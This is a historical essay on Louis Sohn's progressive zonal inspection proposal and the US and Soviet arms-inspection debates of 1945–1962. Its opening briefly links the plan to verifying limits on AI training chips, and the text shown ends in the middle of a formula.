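# Progressive zonal inspection: Louis Sohn's disarmament proposal of 1962 and its bearing on the inspection of AI data centres

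## The dispute over inspecting retained arms, 1945–1961

Progressive zonal inspection was a plan for checking disarmament by opening a country to inspectors one area at a time as it reduced its weapons. Each state would divide its territory into zones and list what it held there, other parties would choose which zones to open, and inspectors would reach the whole country only by the end of the process. The United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Toward a World Without War* (1962), a pamphlet for the general public, credits the idea to Louis Sohn, a professor at Harvard Law School. The United States included a version of it in the treaty outline it presented in Geneva on 18 April 1962, but the Soviet Union rejected it. No government ever carried out the plan. States that agreed to limit the specialised chips used to train AI models would face a similar problem, because they could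 easily count the chips in a declared building but would struggle to confirm that there were none elsewhere.

Sohn proposed his plan to settle an argument that had run for some fifteen years. American and Soviet negotiators agreed that inspectors should watch weapons being destroyed, but disagreed about whether inspectors should also look at the weapons a state was still allowed to keep, its retained arms.

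### Counting what is destroyed and what is left

Suppose a state declares 1,000 missiles and promises to destroy 30 percent of them. Inspectors can check the destruction with access to a single yard. The state brings 300 missiles there, and the inspectors count them, confirm they are real and watch the crews cut them up. They don't need to know anything about the rest of the country. The state has good reason to help, because it gets no credit for missiles that nobody saw destroyed.

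Whether the state now holds only 700 missiles is a much harder thing to establish. The number remaining (R) is the number it really had at the start (S), less the number destroyed (D), plus whatever it has built since (P):

R = S − D + P

Inspectors at the destruction yard measure only D, the number of missiles destroyed. If the state actually started with 1,200 missiles, it still has 900 after destroying 300. If its factories made another 300 in the meantime, its stock has not shrunk at all. To rule out both possibilities, inspectors must count the declared missiles at their bases, watch the known factories, and satisfy themselves that there are no other bases or factories. This last task has no natural limit, because an undeclared site could be anywhere in the country.

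The US agency made the same distinction for nuclear material. Inspectors can easily supervise the transfer of an agreed quantity of uranium out of military stocks. But a ban on making more would require the state to disclose all its plants, admit inspectors to them, and accept some check for secret ones.

Not knowing how many arms a state has can make it hard even to agree on how many to destroy. In 1957 the Soviet Union proposed that each side cut its armaments by 15 percent, with only partial inspection. Harold Stassen, in *Informal Memorandum From the Chairman of the Delegation to the Subcommittee*, replied for the United States that nobody on his side could tell what total the 15 percent referred to. He suggested that each side instead list specific quantities of identified weapon types and deliver them to depots under international supervision. All the weapons were to have been built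 since the Second World War, which would have kept states from handing in old weapons.

Stassen's scheme left the remainder unexamined, which he could accept because the first step was small. That step would have cut each side's armed forces to 2.5 million men. He offered the prospect of further cuts, to 2.1 million and perhaps 1.7 million, on condition that inspection expanded too. Tying the two together makes sense because a few hundred hidden weapons change little while each side keeps thousands, but could decide a war once each side is supposed to have none. The case for searching the whole country is therefore weakest at the beginning and gets stronger as disarmament goes on.

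### Which comes first, control or disarmament

The two governments took their positions before either had much experience of negotiating about nuclear weapons. Finkelstein (1962) recounts in *Arms Inspection* that the American, British and Canadian heads of government called in November 1945 for safeguards "by way of inspection and other means". In June 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch plan, named after its delegate Bernard Baruch, under which an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities. The United States would give up its bombs once that system worked. The Soviet plan of the same month reversed this order. States would renounce atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty's entry into force, and Soviet delegates later made clear that they would accept controls only after the prohibitions had taken effect.

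Only the United States had atomic bombs in 1946, so the order of steps in each plan favoured the country that proposed it. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have disarmed before anyone could inspect the Soviet Union, whereas the Baruch plan would have put inspectors in the Soviet Union while the Americans still had the bomb.

By 1961 the weapons had changed, and each side had reduced its preferred sequence to a slogan. The Soviet slogan was "no more control than there is disarmament", and the Western one reversed the words. Nikita Khrushchev explained the Soviet reasoning to John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, on 27 July 1961. In the Soviet record, *Continuation of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961), he argues that inspectors at each stage should confirm that stage's measures and not inspect anything that belongs to the next. If inspection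 of everything came first, the other side would learn what the Soviet Union had, might find that the balance was not what it had supposed, and could then lose interest in disarming. He says that once all weapons and armies were gone, there would be nothing left to spy on and inspectors could go anywhere.

This was a serious position, however Soviet diplomats used it. Finkelstein, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, had no sympathy for Soviet tactics, but he accepted that Soviet military strength depended on secrecy far more than Western strength did. A full inventory in the first year would have deprived the Soviet Union of that secrecy in return for a modest reduction in arms.

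The Soviet government also often said that it would accept any controls the West wanted, provided the West first accepted the Soviet programme for total disarmament. Valerian Zorin, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, repeated the offer to McCloy in June 1961, according to the State Department's *Telegram 5878 to Certain Diplomatic Missions, June 30*. Khrushchev's account of the stages shows that the offer did not cover the years before disarmament was complete, when both sides would still be heavily armed.

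Those years worried the Americans. Adlai Stevenson, the US ambassador to the United Nations, put their case in November 1961, in a debate summarised in the United Nations' *First Committee, 1195th Meeting* (1961). He argued that the remaining weapons were the dangerous ones, and that it was pointless to verify that a state had destroyed one weapon if it might be building two others in its place. Under the Soviet rule, a state could scrap only its obsolete equipment and finish the first stage of disarmament with a bigger arsenal than it had at the start.

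The importance of inspection as an obstacle can be overstated. Finkelstein cites the British politician Philip Noel-Baker, who held that the disagreements of 1952 and of 1954 to 1957 were really about how far to cut. Finkelstein also suspects that governments sometimes preferred to argue about inspection in the abstract because bargaining over particular weapons would have exposed their strategic concerns. This is plausible for the 1950s, but even two governments that sincerely wanted the same cuts would have faced the logical difficulty with inspection.

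### The inspection zones of 1955–1958

One way around the difficulty was to inspect only part of a country. At the Geneva summit of July 1955, President Eisenhower had proposed Open Skies, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would exchange military blueprints and allow unrestricted aerial photography of all their territory. Soviet leaders would not open their whole country, but from late 1956 they offered limited zones for aerial inspection, first in central Europe and then, in a paper of 30 April 1957, in the Far East and North America as well.

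The American, Soviet, British, French and Canadian governments discussed the zones behind closed doors in a subcommittee of the UN Disarmament Commission. Stassen objected to the proposed boundaries. In the area spanning the Pacific, Soviet negotiators had offered 32 percent of Soviet territory, much of it thinly developed and lightly garrisoned, and had asked for 77 percent of the United States, including the nuclear test sites, a major atomic plant and many large air bases. In Europe, he wanted the zone moved north and east, towards the Soviet Union.

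Stassen's test of a fair zone required that the two alliances open roughly equal areas, that the shares of American and Soviet territory be similar, and that the places inside have comparable significance. The first two conditions could be measured on a map. For the third, judging the military significance of Soviet territory required knowing what was there, and the Americans wanted inspection because they did not know. As long as the parties had to agree on the zones beforehand, each had good grounds to suspect that the other had drawn them to leave out its most important sites.

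The Soviet proposals would also have cut American forces in Germany by a third, which Stassen called unacceptable. In the spring of 1958 the United States proposed a simpler area, asking the UN Security Council to endorse an inspection zone in the Arctic to guard against surprise attack across the pole. The zone would have covered the whole northern edge of the Soviet Union, but Alaska was the only American state or territory in it. The Soviet Union vetoed the proposal on 2 May 1958. A conference of experts on surprise attack, held in Geneva at the end of that year, also ended without agreement.

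### The sentence that McCloy and Zorin left out

In September 1959 Khrushchev changed the subject of the talks by proposing to the UN General Assembly that all states abolish their armed forces within four years. Under this plan, known as general and complete disarmament, states would retain only the non-nuclear forces they needed to keep order at home. The General Assembly endorsed the goal that November. A Ten-Nation Committee, with five Western and five communist members, began work on it in 1960 but collapsed that June when the Soviet delegation walked out.

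McCloy and Zorin met in Washington, Moscow and New York between June and September 1961 to restart negotiations. They agreed on eight principles, which Zorin and Stevenson (1961) sent to the General Assembly on 20 September as the *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations*. Disarmament would proceed in stages, each with a time limit, and no state was to gain a military advantage at any point. Paragraph 6, on control, called for an International Disarmament Organization whose inspectors would have "unrestricted access without veto" wherever effective verification required it. The extent of control would depend on what was needed to verify "the disarmament measures being carried out in each stage".

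Both governments could sign that because each could interpret it differently. If the "measure" is the destruction of 300 missiles, inspectors only have to verify that those missiles are destroyed, but if it is a ceiling of 700, they have to count the missiles that remain and search for any others.

The American draft had contained one more sentence, which would have ruled out the first reading. According to Stevenson's account in the United Nations record, it required verification to ensure that agreed reductions took place and that retained forces and arms did not exceed agreed levels at any stage. The sentence seems to have been added late, because the draft principles in the State Department's *Telegram 428 to USUN, September 2*, contain nothing like it, although a few words of the surviving copy are illegible. The Americans submitted their text on 14 September, and Zorin then accepted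 all of it except that sentence.

McCloy had to decide quickly whether to give up the sentence. He and Arthur Dean, a New York lawyer on the American team, recommended to Kennedy that the United States drop it and sign. They argued in *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations to the Department* that refusing over a single sentence would look like a pretext, and that agreement would end the Soviet "monopoly" on general and complete disarmament as a cause. They planned to protect the American position by restating it in a letter, in the US disarmament plan and in public debate. Washington was less enthusiastic. It had warned in its instructions of 2 September that an agreement on principles, during the Berlin crisis and a new round of Soviet nuclear tests, would be "a sham rather than reality". On 19 September Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, thought he could accept the agreement,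 provided the press understood that it was not a disarmament agreement.

The Joint Statement went out on 20 September with a letter from McCloy and a reply from Zorin, both of the same date. McCloy's letter set out the sentence missing from the statement and called it "a key element in the United States position". According to Stevenson, the Soviet government regarded the checking of retained forces as international espionage, a charge that Soviet delegates later repeated at Geneva. The exchange of letters only reserved the point for later negotiation, as McCloy and Dean had expected.

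Eight weeks later Zorin and Stevenson argued about it before the General Assembly's First Committee. Zorin complained that the first stage of the American plan contained only one practical disarmament measure, a reduction of each side's forces to 2.1 million men, while inspectors would see all remaining forces, the atomic industry and the means of delivering nuclear weapons. He understated the American offer, which also included cuts in armaments. His complaint about proportion had more merit, since the plan did require very wide inspection at the stage when the two sides had given up the least.

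### The Eighteen-Nation Committee

The General Assembly unanimously adopted the agreed principles on 20 December 1961, and a new conference, the Eighteen-Nation Committee, opened in Geneva on 14 March 1962. It consisted of the ten earlier members and eight more: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). France, though a member, did not attend. Dean led the American delegation and Zorin the Soviet one. Both had worked on the Joint Statement and now had to turn it into a treaty. Joseph Godber, a junior minister, usually spoke for Britain. The foreign ministers attended for the opening weeks.

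The committee soon had two main texts before it, listed in a United Nations report on its work as the Soviet draft treaty of 15 March and the US outline of 18 April. The opening speeches were closer on inspection than the previous autumn's record would suggest. Rusk told the committee that secrecy and disarmament were "fundamentally incompatible". Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, said that his government took nobody at his word and wanted no loopholes for the secret production of arms once disarmament had begun. Taken literally, this was a demand to inspect more than the places where arms were destroyed, and the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency quoted it as support for the American proposals. But Gromyko did not say how inspectors would find a secret factory in a country that still had most of its weapons and did not want them seen.

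## Sohn's plan to disarm and inspect by territory, 1960–1961

Sohn had offered an answer fifteen months before Gromyko spoke, at the sixth Pugwash conference, held in Moscow from 27 November to 5 December 1960. The Pugwash conferences were private meetings at which scientists from East and West discussed nuclear weapons. Soviet participants at the Moscow meeting challenged the Americans to produce a concrete inspection plan, with phases to match the stages of disarmament. Sohn spoke to Harvard's student newspaper, the Harvard Crimson, soon after he got home. He had been one of two lawyers among the 75 people there, and had put forward four suggestions. Under one of them, the United States and the Soviet Union would each disarm one region at a time, with the other side choosing the region.

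### From world law to territory

Sohn came from what was then Austria-Hungary, earned a law degree in Poland in 1935 and moved to the United States to study at Harvard Law School. Harvard Law School (2006) calls him a key player in the 1945 San Francisco conference, which produced the UN Charter. He was a UN legal officer in 1950 and 1951, according to the biographical entry *Sohn, Louis B. 1914-2006*, and became a full professor at Harvard in 1953.

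Sohn's best-known work on disarmament, *World Peace through World Law* (1958), was far more ambitious than the territorial plan. He wrote it with Grenville Clark, a New York lawyer, as a set of draft amendments to the UN Charter. According to Baratta's *The Clark-Sohn Plan*, the peoples of the world would elect the General Assembly, which would make binding law on peace and security, and the Security Council and its veto would disappear. National forces would shrink step by step over ten years until only a World Peace Force had arms.

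By 1960 Sohn was also working with a group of scientists and strategists around Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had more modest aims. He sat with Henry Kissinger and the engineer Jerome Wiesner on the board that planned *Arms Control* (1960), a special issue of Daedalus, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Sohn's essay in the issue dealt with adjudication and enforcement, and the economist Thomas Schelling contributed one on reciprocal measures. The Academy then ran a summer study on arms control, which led to a short book edited by David Frisch, *Arms reduction* (1961). Finkelstein cites Sohn's chapter in the book, "Phasing of Arms Reduction: The Territorial Method", as the source of the idea, which he calls "ingenious". Sohn also published an article that year, "Disarmament and Arms Control by Territories", listed in Academic Influence's *Louis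 B. Sohn*.

The people around Sohn may have influenced him. *World Peace through World Law* depends on a world legislature and courts that states obey, while two hostile governments could carry out most of the territorial plan between themselves, each making its choices in its own interest.

### A tenth of the weapons or a tenth of the country

In a talk at Harvard in March 1961, Sohn said that the two powers disagreed about means, not ends. The Soviet government wanted control in proportion to disarmament, so that a ten percent cut in arms would bring a ten percent increase in inspection. He thought that disarming "by territory rather than by arms" might satisfy both sides, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Sohn Discusses Arms Control*.

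The Soviet rule is unworkable if a state cuts weapons all over the country. Suppose it scraps 100 of its 1,000 missiles, ten from each of ten provinces. To confirm that 900 remain, inspectors have to search all ten provinces, so a tenth of the disarmament requires full inspection. But if the 100 missiles are all the missiles in one province, inspectors only have to search that province to confirm that none remain there, so the same cut requires a tenth of the inspection.

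In these two accounts, Sohn's plan begins with each state dividing its arms equally among sharply bounded regions. He spoke of "several" regions in December and of ten in March. Because the regions must hold equal arms, they could differ greatly in area, with a small zone around a cluster of bases and a huge one in Siberia. Once the division is complete, the state may no longer move arms between regions.

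Under Sohn's plan, each side names one of the other's regions about every six months. Inspectors enter that region and the state disarms it completely, which Sohn called "fully controlled total disarmament". In regions not yet chosen, the state keeps its weapons, and the other side doesn't learn where they are. Ten regions at that pace would take five years, a year longer than Khrushchev had proposed for abolishing all armed forces.

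### Why divide evenly

Sohn's plan uses the same incentive as the rule for sharing a cake in which one child cuts and the other chooses. The child who cuts expects to be left with the smaller piece, so they cut evenly. In Sohn's plan, however, the chooser picks a piece to be destroyed, and the divider keeps the rest.

If a state with 1,000 missiles of equal value and ten zones puts 100 in each zone, it loses 100 in the first round whatever its rival does. If it puts 550 in one zone and 50 in each of the others, it loses either 50 or 550. The even split is the safest because the fullest of ten zones must hold at least a tenth of the total, so no division can bring the worst case below 100.

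Sohn told The Harvard Crimson that there would be no danger of cheating, since the other side might choose one of the overstocked regions. That was too strong, because children can see the cake and a government can't see into its rival's zones. If the rival picks blindly, the uneven split costs the state exactly as much on average as the even one:

(1/10 × 550) + (9/10 × 50) = 100

What matters is how well the rival can guess. Let q be the probability that it picks the full zone. The state's expected loss in the first round is then

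550q + 50(1 − q) = 50 + 500q

which is more than 100 as soon as q is above one in ten. Any intelligence that is better than guesswork therefore makes it costly to concentrate forces, and both powers had spies and reconnaissance. Even against a blind rival, few general staffs would accept a one-in-ten chance of losing more than half their missiles in six months, when the other side was losing a tenth, for the sake of probably saving 50.

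The formula also shows how a state might cheat. If it can make a nearly empty zone look heavily armed, q falls below one in ten and the expected loss falls towards 50. In a passage that Finkelstein quotes, Schelling and Morton Halperin warned that sampling an intelligent adversary differs from ordinary statistical sampling for this reason. A government that knows its rival has a limited number of inspections may create suspicious evidence to use them up.

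Real forces are a mixture of bombers, tanks, ships and missiles, which the two sides may value differently. The plan has a clear advantage here over the negotiated zones of 1957, because the sides don't have to agree on what each zone is worth. The state that draws the ten zones only has to make them equal by its own reckoning, so it believes it loses a tenth of its military strength whichever zone its rival chooses. The rival may fear bombers more than tanks, and can choose the zone whose forces it most wants removed. If it has a fair idea of what the zones contain, it believes it has removed at least a tenth of the other side's strength, because the best of ten zones can't be worth less than the average. Each government could therefore finish a round thinking it had done no worse than the other, which is roughly what the agreed principles of 1961 required when they ruled out military advantage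 at any stage.

### The ten zones with a false declaration

Now suppose the state declares 1,000 missiles but has 1,200. In an ordinary ten percent cut, it destroys 100 missiles instead of 120 and keeps the 200 it never declared.

Under the territorial plan, no quota is based on the declared total, so a state gains nothing by understating it. If the state has spread its missiles evenly, the chosen zone holds 120, and the state has to give up all of them. Inspectors only have to establish that nothing is left in that zone, which they can do without knowing the size of the original stock. If the state has instead hidden all 200 extra missiles in a single zone, they survive until the rival picks it, which must happen by the tenth round.

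After three rounds, three zones are open to inspectors and empty of arms, and about three-tenths of the state's arms are gone. Control and disarmament advance at the same rate, which fits both the Soviet slogan and the Western one. This is the plan's best feature, and it depends on the state giving up all its arms in the zones that inspectors enter.

The nine closed zones would have hidden the locations of a state's remaining missiles for years, but a rival could have made a good estimate of the total within six months. If the state had divided its missiles evenly among the ten zones and inspectors had found 120 in the first, the rival could have multiplied by ten to estimate 1,200. Sohn's plan would have protected Soviet bases from being targeted, but it would not have removed Khrushchev's worry that inspection would reveal the true balance of forces too early.

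### Gaps in the plan

The ban on shifting arms between zones is hard to enforce. A state that learns which zone its rival has picked could drive mobile missiles over the boundary the same night, so inspectors have to watch the roads, railways and airfields. Because any zone might be picked, they have to be on every boundary from the start, before the state has destroyed any weapons. This is a small amount of inspection compared with a search of the whole country, but Khrushchev's rule, taken strictly, did not allow it.

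New production is another difficulty. While a state gave up 100 missiles over six months, factories in its closed zones could build 100 more. A treaty could forbid this, but inspectors could not check the ban in zones they were not allowed to enter. The problem would shrink with each round as the rival chose more zones for inspection, eventually including those with the factories.

Some forces can't be divided evenly among ten zones. A state with four missile bases has to leave at least six zones without one and make up the difference with other weapons, but its rival may care only about the missiles. Submarines are harder still to divide. Finkelstein noted that both powers were coming to rely on missile submarines, which stay hidden by moving. A submarine on patrol is in no zone, so a treaty would have to assign it to a home port and rely on its return.

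A rival might also choose a zone because of where it is. If it picked the region along a disputed frontier, the state would have to leave that frontier undefended for years while neighbours outside the treaty kept their armies. The state draws the zones, so it could run them inland from the border in long strips, but then every zone would include part of the frontier, and any choice would leave a gap in its defences.

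The inspectors would still have to search the zone, and Sohn's plan doesn't make a well-hidden missile easier to find. A tenth of the Soviet Union by area is more than two million square kilometres, about four times the size of France. The inspectors would have years to search it, since a zone stays open once it is chosen. Any missile they found there would be a violation, with no need to argue about numbers.

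The physicist Leo Szilard doubted that this line of work was worth pursuing. In *On Disarmament* (1961), a paper for that year's Pugwash meeting at Stowe, Vermont, he argued that inspection looked almost insoluble only because people had got used to imagining a foolproof treaty that would set out every inspection measure in detail. Sohn's plan partly escapes this criticism. Its rules are detailed, but it depends less on inspectors catching every violation than on each government's fear of what the other will choose.

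### Inspection by zone without disarmament by zone

The version that governments took up in 1962 kept the zones and still let the other side choose among them, but it no longer required a state to give up everything in the chosen zone. Instead, states would reduce their arms across the whole country by agreed percentages, and inspectors would use the zones to check what was left. This gave inspectors a very different job from the one in the earlier plan. The table shows a state that began with 100 missiles in each of ten zones and has destroyed 300 of them. In the inspection-only column, it has destroyed 30 in each zone.

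| | Territorial disarmament | Inspection by zone only |
|---|---|---|
| Zones open to inspectors | 3 | 3 |
| Missiles left in the country | 700 | 700 |
| Of these, in open zones | 0 | 210 |
| Of these, in closed zones | 700 | 490 |

Under territorial disarmament, inspectors never see a missile that the state is entitled to keep, so Sohn's original plan avoided the dispute over inspecting retained arms. The later version, inspection by zone, only spread that dispute out over time, because inspectors see 210 retained missiles in their operational positions.

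Inspectors also have a harder task in a zone that may lawfully contain 70 missiles than in an emptied one, where a single missile proves a violation. They need a reliable declaration for the zone and a complete count, because an undeclared missile looks just like the legal ones around it. The state will also want to move its forces between zones for training and repair, so inspectors have to track this lawful traffic for as long as the agreement lasts.

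A state also has less reason to divide its arms evenly among its zones. If it has declared its forces honestly, it loses some secrecy when a zone is inspected but no weapons, so it can put half its missiles in one zone without risking them. Because opening a zone no longer disarms it, the parties have to negotiate how many zones should be open by the time a given share of the arms is gone. Sohn's plan fixed that ratio automatically. Without a fixed ratio, the parties could at every stage resume their old argument over whether inspection was moving faster than disarmament.

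Governments had good reasons to accept this drawback. A general staff can plan much more easily for a force that is 30 percent smaller everywhere than for one removed entirely from three zones, and a state that cuts by percentage can scrap its oldest weapons. In November 1962, Finkelstein wrote that the inspection-only version was a promising way to limit how much each side learned about the other's strategic sites, since too much of that information might make both feel less safe. He also expected it to save money, and pointed out that states would draw their own zones, naturally with their own security in mind.

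Finkelstein also suggested that the sampling need not be geographical. A state could list its arms factories, depots or military units, and inspectors could visit a selection, provided that any item on the list could be chosen and the state could not move things around in the meantime. He thought inspectors should in some cases also sample unlisted factories, to check whether any were making weapons.

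### From Pugwash to the House of Commons

The first reports from Moscow were hopeful but vague. Sohn told The Harvard Crimson that the Russians were extremely serious about disarmament, perhaps more so than the Americans, and that they feared both accidental war and the spread of nuclear weapons to small countries. John Edsall, a Harvard biochemist who had also been there, believed the Russians were sincere too, but said they had not thoroughly examined how an effective inspection system would work.

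British politicians were discussing a vague version of the idea by early 1962. On 21 February, according to Hansard (1962), the British parliamentary record, the Labour member Christopher Mayhew urged the government to consider a "spot check" proposed by "a Scandinavian expert". He argued that Russians had disliked inspection by foreigners for centuries, for political and psychological reasons as well as fear of spies, so a lighter scheme might have some chance. Godber presumed that he meant Dr. Sohn. In the same exchange another Labour member, Arthur Henderson, asked whether each measure of disarmament could be verified "without probing into the remaining armaments". Sohn's original plan came close to doing that, but neither Henderson nor Godber connected it to the question.

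A spot check involves inspecting the chosen zone but not disarming it. Ministers spoke of the idea in the same narrower sense once the Geneva conference had opened. Lord Home, the Foreign Secretary, told the conference on 20 March that inspection by sampling held considerable promise. According to Hansard, Godber told the Commons on 26 March that the idea had come from Pugwash and that he had raised it with some of the Russians at Geneva, hoping for "more of a glimmer of response" than he had so far had. The next day Rusk said that the United States was ready to put forward detailed plans and proposed a special sub-committee to study the subject.

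Edward Heath, who spoke for the Foreign Office in the Commons, said on 11 April that sampling was "the essence of Dr. Sohn's proposals". By then, sampling was the only part still under discussion. According to Hansard, Heath added that the Soviet delegation had neither answered Home's request for its views nor shown any interest in Rusk's sub-committee.

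## The zonal clause in the US outline of April 1962

On 27 March 1962, a week after Home had praised inspection by sampling, Rusk told the Geneva conference that the United States could put forward detailed plans for it. President Kennedy had authorised his delegates to discuss sampling and zones, but the Defense Department had not agreed to the details of any such plan. Three weeks later the United States presented a zonal scheme anyway, worded as an example of what a treaty might contain.

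### Seven weeks in Washington

Kennedy's senior advisers took up inspection on 1 March, two weeks before the conference opened. Ewell's *Memorandum for the Record* (1962), a note of that day's White House staff meeting, mentions "increasing pressure to come up with something concrete" on disarmament. The Committee of Principals, the senior officials who coordinated arms control policy, met the same afternoon. Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, and Wiesner, by now Kennedy's science adviser, stressed that the delegation needed a specific position on inspection. Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, was not sure his department could agree to a zonal system, according to Kaysen's *Memorandum from Kaysen for the Record, March 1* (1962).

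Wiesner took the matter to Kennedy five days later, in his *Memorandum from Wiesner to President Kennedy, March 6*. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had commented on zones in its latest paper but did not feel ready to propose anything. Wiesner argued that nobody would take an American plan seriously unless it came with at least a general concept of inspection that balanced "the degree of access required with the degree of disarmament achieved". He had helped plan the 1960 issue of Daedalus with Sohn and may well have known the territorial plan, though he did not mention Sohn to the president.

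William Foster, the agency's director, described the proposed system to Kennedy that day as "a zonal random sampling" that might need 2,000 people at first. The others agreed to avoid numbers, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record, March 7* (1962), and the American outline gave no number of inspectors. They also decided at the meeting that states could go on building arms to modernise their forces, which would make inspection harder. Wiesner had pointed out that if a treaty banned all production, any newly built weapon would prove a violation. With production allowed, inspectors would have to distinguish permitted new missiles from forbidden ones.

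Two documents from 9 March give different impressions of how settled the policy was. *Memorandum from Kaysen to President Kennedy, March 9* states that the United States would offer a zonal system in which the amount of inspection depended on the amount of disarmament. According to Foster's *Memorandum for the File, March 9* (1962), which lists the decisions Kennedy made at noon that day, the delegates were authorised only to discuss sampling, "perhaps accompanied by progressive zonal techniques". The delegates left for Geneva the next morning.

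The Defense Department's doubts probably explain the form the proposal took. In *Memorandum from Fisher to Kaysen, March 13*, Adrian Fisher, Foster's deputy, told Kaysen that Defense had not yet cleared seven points (a to g) in the agency's paper on verification. Delegates could use these points only if they made them "illustrative rather than definite". Fisher did not repeat the points, so their link to the zonal clause of 18 April is a guess, but that clause is also a list of features offered as an illustration.

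Rusk returned from Geneva with little reason to expect the Soviet Union to welcome any kind of inspection. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of NSC Discussion, March 28*, he told the National Security Council that Gromyko had said even one inspector could do great damage. Gromyko was talking about a nuclear test ban, which would have needed far fewer inspectors than Foster's 2,000.

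The delegation in Geneva then asked urgently for a treaty text. The *Memorandum from Conger to Committee of Principals, April 6* (1962) enclosed a list of the issues that Kennedy still had to settle, including categories of weapons, limits on production and the arms of reserve forces. The list did not include zones, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff had doubts about them too. The *Memorandum from Kaysen to President Kennedy, April 5* had warned that tabling a text in general terms and working out the details later had "obvious dangers", because delegates without clear instructions might drift into positions Washington did not want. The United States nevertheless tabled the zonal clause in general terms, with the details to be worked out later.

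In October 1961 Foster set up a group of officials from the Pentagon, the CIA, the Atomic Energy Commission, the White House and his own agency to work out how to inspect a comprehensive disarmament programme. The group reported in July 1962, three months after the United States had tabled its outline. According to the Office of the Historian's *Report of the Inspection Study Group*, its members thought that nobody could fix the minimum amount of inspection until teams had tested the equipment and techniques in the field.

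Arthur Dean presented the outline on 18 April. *New Arms Plan* (1962), a Reuters report printed the next day in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, highlighted the outline's suggestion of "progressive zonal inspection of selected areas".

### The timetable, the depots and the factories

The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Blueprint for the Peace Race* (1962) contains the outline's full text. Stage I would last three years. Each year, the United States, the Soviet Union and other specified states would destroy a tenth of their original stock of every type of weapon in ten categories, from heavy bombers and intercontinental missiles to tanks and artillery. Stage II would take another three years and halve what was left. Stage III would remove the rest, apart from non-nuclear arms for keeping internal order, over a period the parties would have to agree on. A state that began with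 1,000 missiles would therefore have 700 after three years, 350 after six and none at the end.

States would stop making fissile material for weapons in Stage I but would not begin to cut their stocks of nuclear warheads until Stage II. The Americans put off these cuts because they thought the stocks too difficult to inspect, according to Foster's note of 9 March.

Under the outline, an International Disarmament Organization within the framework of the United Nations would check all this. All parties would sit in its General Conference. The major powers would have permanent seats on a smaller Control Council, and an Administrator would run the inspections under the council's direction.

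The organisation would check the destruction of weapons at agreed depots. In the first part of each year a state would bring in the weapons due for elimination, and in the second part it would destroy them or convert them to peaceful uses while inspectors watched. These checks would give a reliable figure for D, the number destroyed, in the equation R = S − D + P.

For new production (P), each state would declare all its arms factories and test sites, and inspectors would have access to them wherever they were. States could build new weapons within an agreed allowance, but for each one they would have to destroy an extra weapon in the same category, so that the total still fell by a tenth of the original stock every year.

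Under Sohn's plan, a state could have gone on making missiles unseen in its closed zones. The US outline's rule on factories dealt with this gap, one of several in the plan, by opening every declared arms factory during Stage I, whichever zone it stood in. The zones could then have hidden only the location of deployed forces and anything the state had not declared. The Soviet government would have had to identify all its missile plants while it still had most of its missiles, so the offer was much less gradual for it than the word "progressive" suggests.

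### How a zone would open

The drafters meant paragraph 3c of section G, the zonal clause, to catch the excess weapons and secret production that inspectors at depots and declared factories would miss. The clause begins with a general rule that the extent of inspection should depend on the amount of disarmament under way and on "the degree of risk" that violations would pose to the other parties. The Soviet slogan contained only the first half of this rule. The second half could justify opening zones faster than weapons were eliminated, particularly near the end of disarmament, when a few hidden missiles would matter most.

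Under the clause, every part of a state's territory would be open to selection from the first day of Stage I. The state itself would divide the territory into zones. At the start of each one-year step, it would declare the total arms and forces in each zone and any other activities the treaty limited. It would not have to reveal their locations within a zone.

These totals would commit the state before it knew which zones the other parties would choose. Suppose it has 90 missiles in a zone and declares 70. If another party then picks that zone, the state can't correct the figure. It would also have to submit a national inventory, and the zone totals would have to add up to it. However, it would make a new declaration every year, and between declarations it could move the 20 extra missiles from one closed zone to another.

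The declarations in the US outline would have revealed more than Sohn's plan. Under his plan, the other side learned nothing directly about a region until it chose that region for inspection, whereas the US outline required a state to report the size and rough distribution of its forces before inspectors entered any zone. Soviet bases would still have been hard to target, but the declarations would have exposed the other secret Khrushchev had described to McCloy, the true balance between the two sides.

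Parties other than the inspected state and its associates would then choose the zones, so an ally could not pick a harmless one on the state's behalf. The International Disarmament Organization would carry out the inspection but would not choose the zones. Once a zone was chosen, the state would have to disclose the exact location of everything in it that the treaty covered.

This second declaration partly answers an objection to inspecting zones without disarming them, which is that an illegal missile looks just like the legal ones around it. If the state lists 70 missiles at seven bases and inspectors find ten more in a forest, they don't need to know the country's total to tell that the ten are illegal, because the forest is not on the list. Inspectors would still have to find the undeclared site, and the clause provided for aerial inspection and mobile ground teams, with free access "in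 so far as agreed measures being verified were concerned". A government could use those words to keep inspectors out of a building it claimed had nothing to do with the treaty.

The clause also called for arrangements against undeclared movements into or out of the zone, though states could still move forces that they had declared. But these controls would apply "during the verification process", and a state might have hours or days to move forces after learning which zone others had chosen and before the first inspectors arrived.

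To reduce the danger of surprise attack, the outline also called for states to give notice of major troop movements and accept observation posts at ports, railway centres, main roads, river crossings and air bases. Observers at these posts might have noticed missiles leaving a zone if the missiles' route passed a post.

An inspected zone would stay open to inspection while inspectors moved on to others, and by the end of Stage III they would have reached the whole country. A state would thus have fewer and fewer places to hide weapons, whereas if inspectors visited each zone only once, it could safely move weapons back into zones they had already searched.

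The outline did not fix a ratio between open zones and destroyed weapons, but the simplest choice would be to keep the share of zones opened equal to the share of weapons destroyed. The table shows a state that spreads 1,000 missiles evenly over its zones and cuts the same number in each.

| Time | Missiles destroyed | Missiles left | Left in open zones | Left in closed zones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
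| Start | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| After one year | 100 | 900 | 90 | 810 |
| End of Stage I | 300 | 700 | 210 | 490 |
| End of Stage II | 650 | 350 | about 228 | about 122 |
| End of Stage III | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If d is the share of missiles destroyed and also the share of zones open, the retained missiles in open zones make up

d(1 − d)

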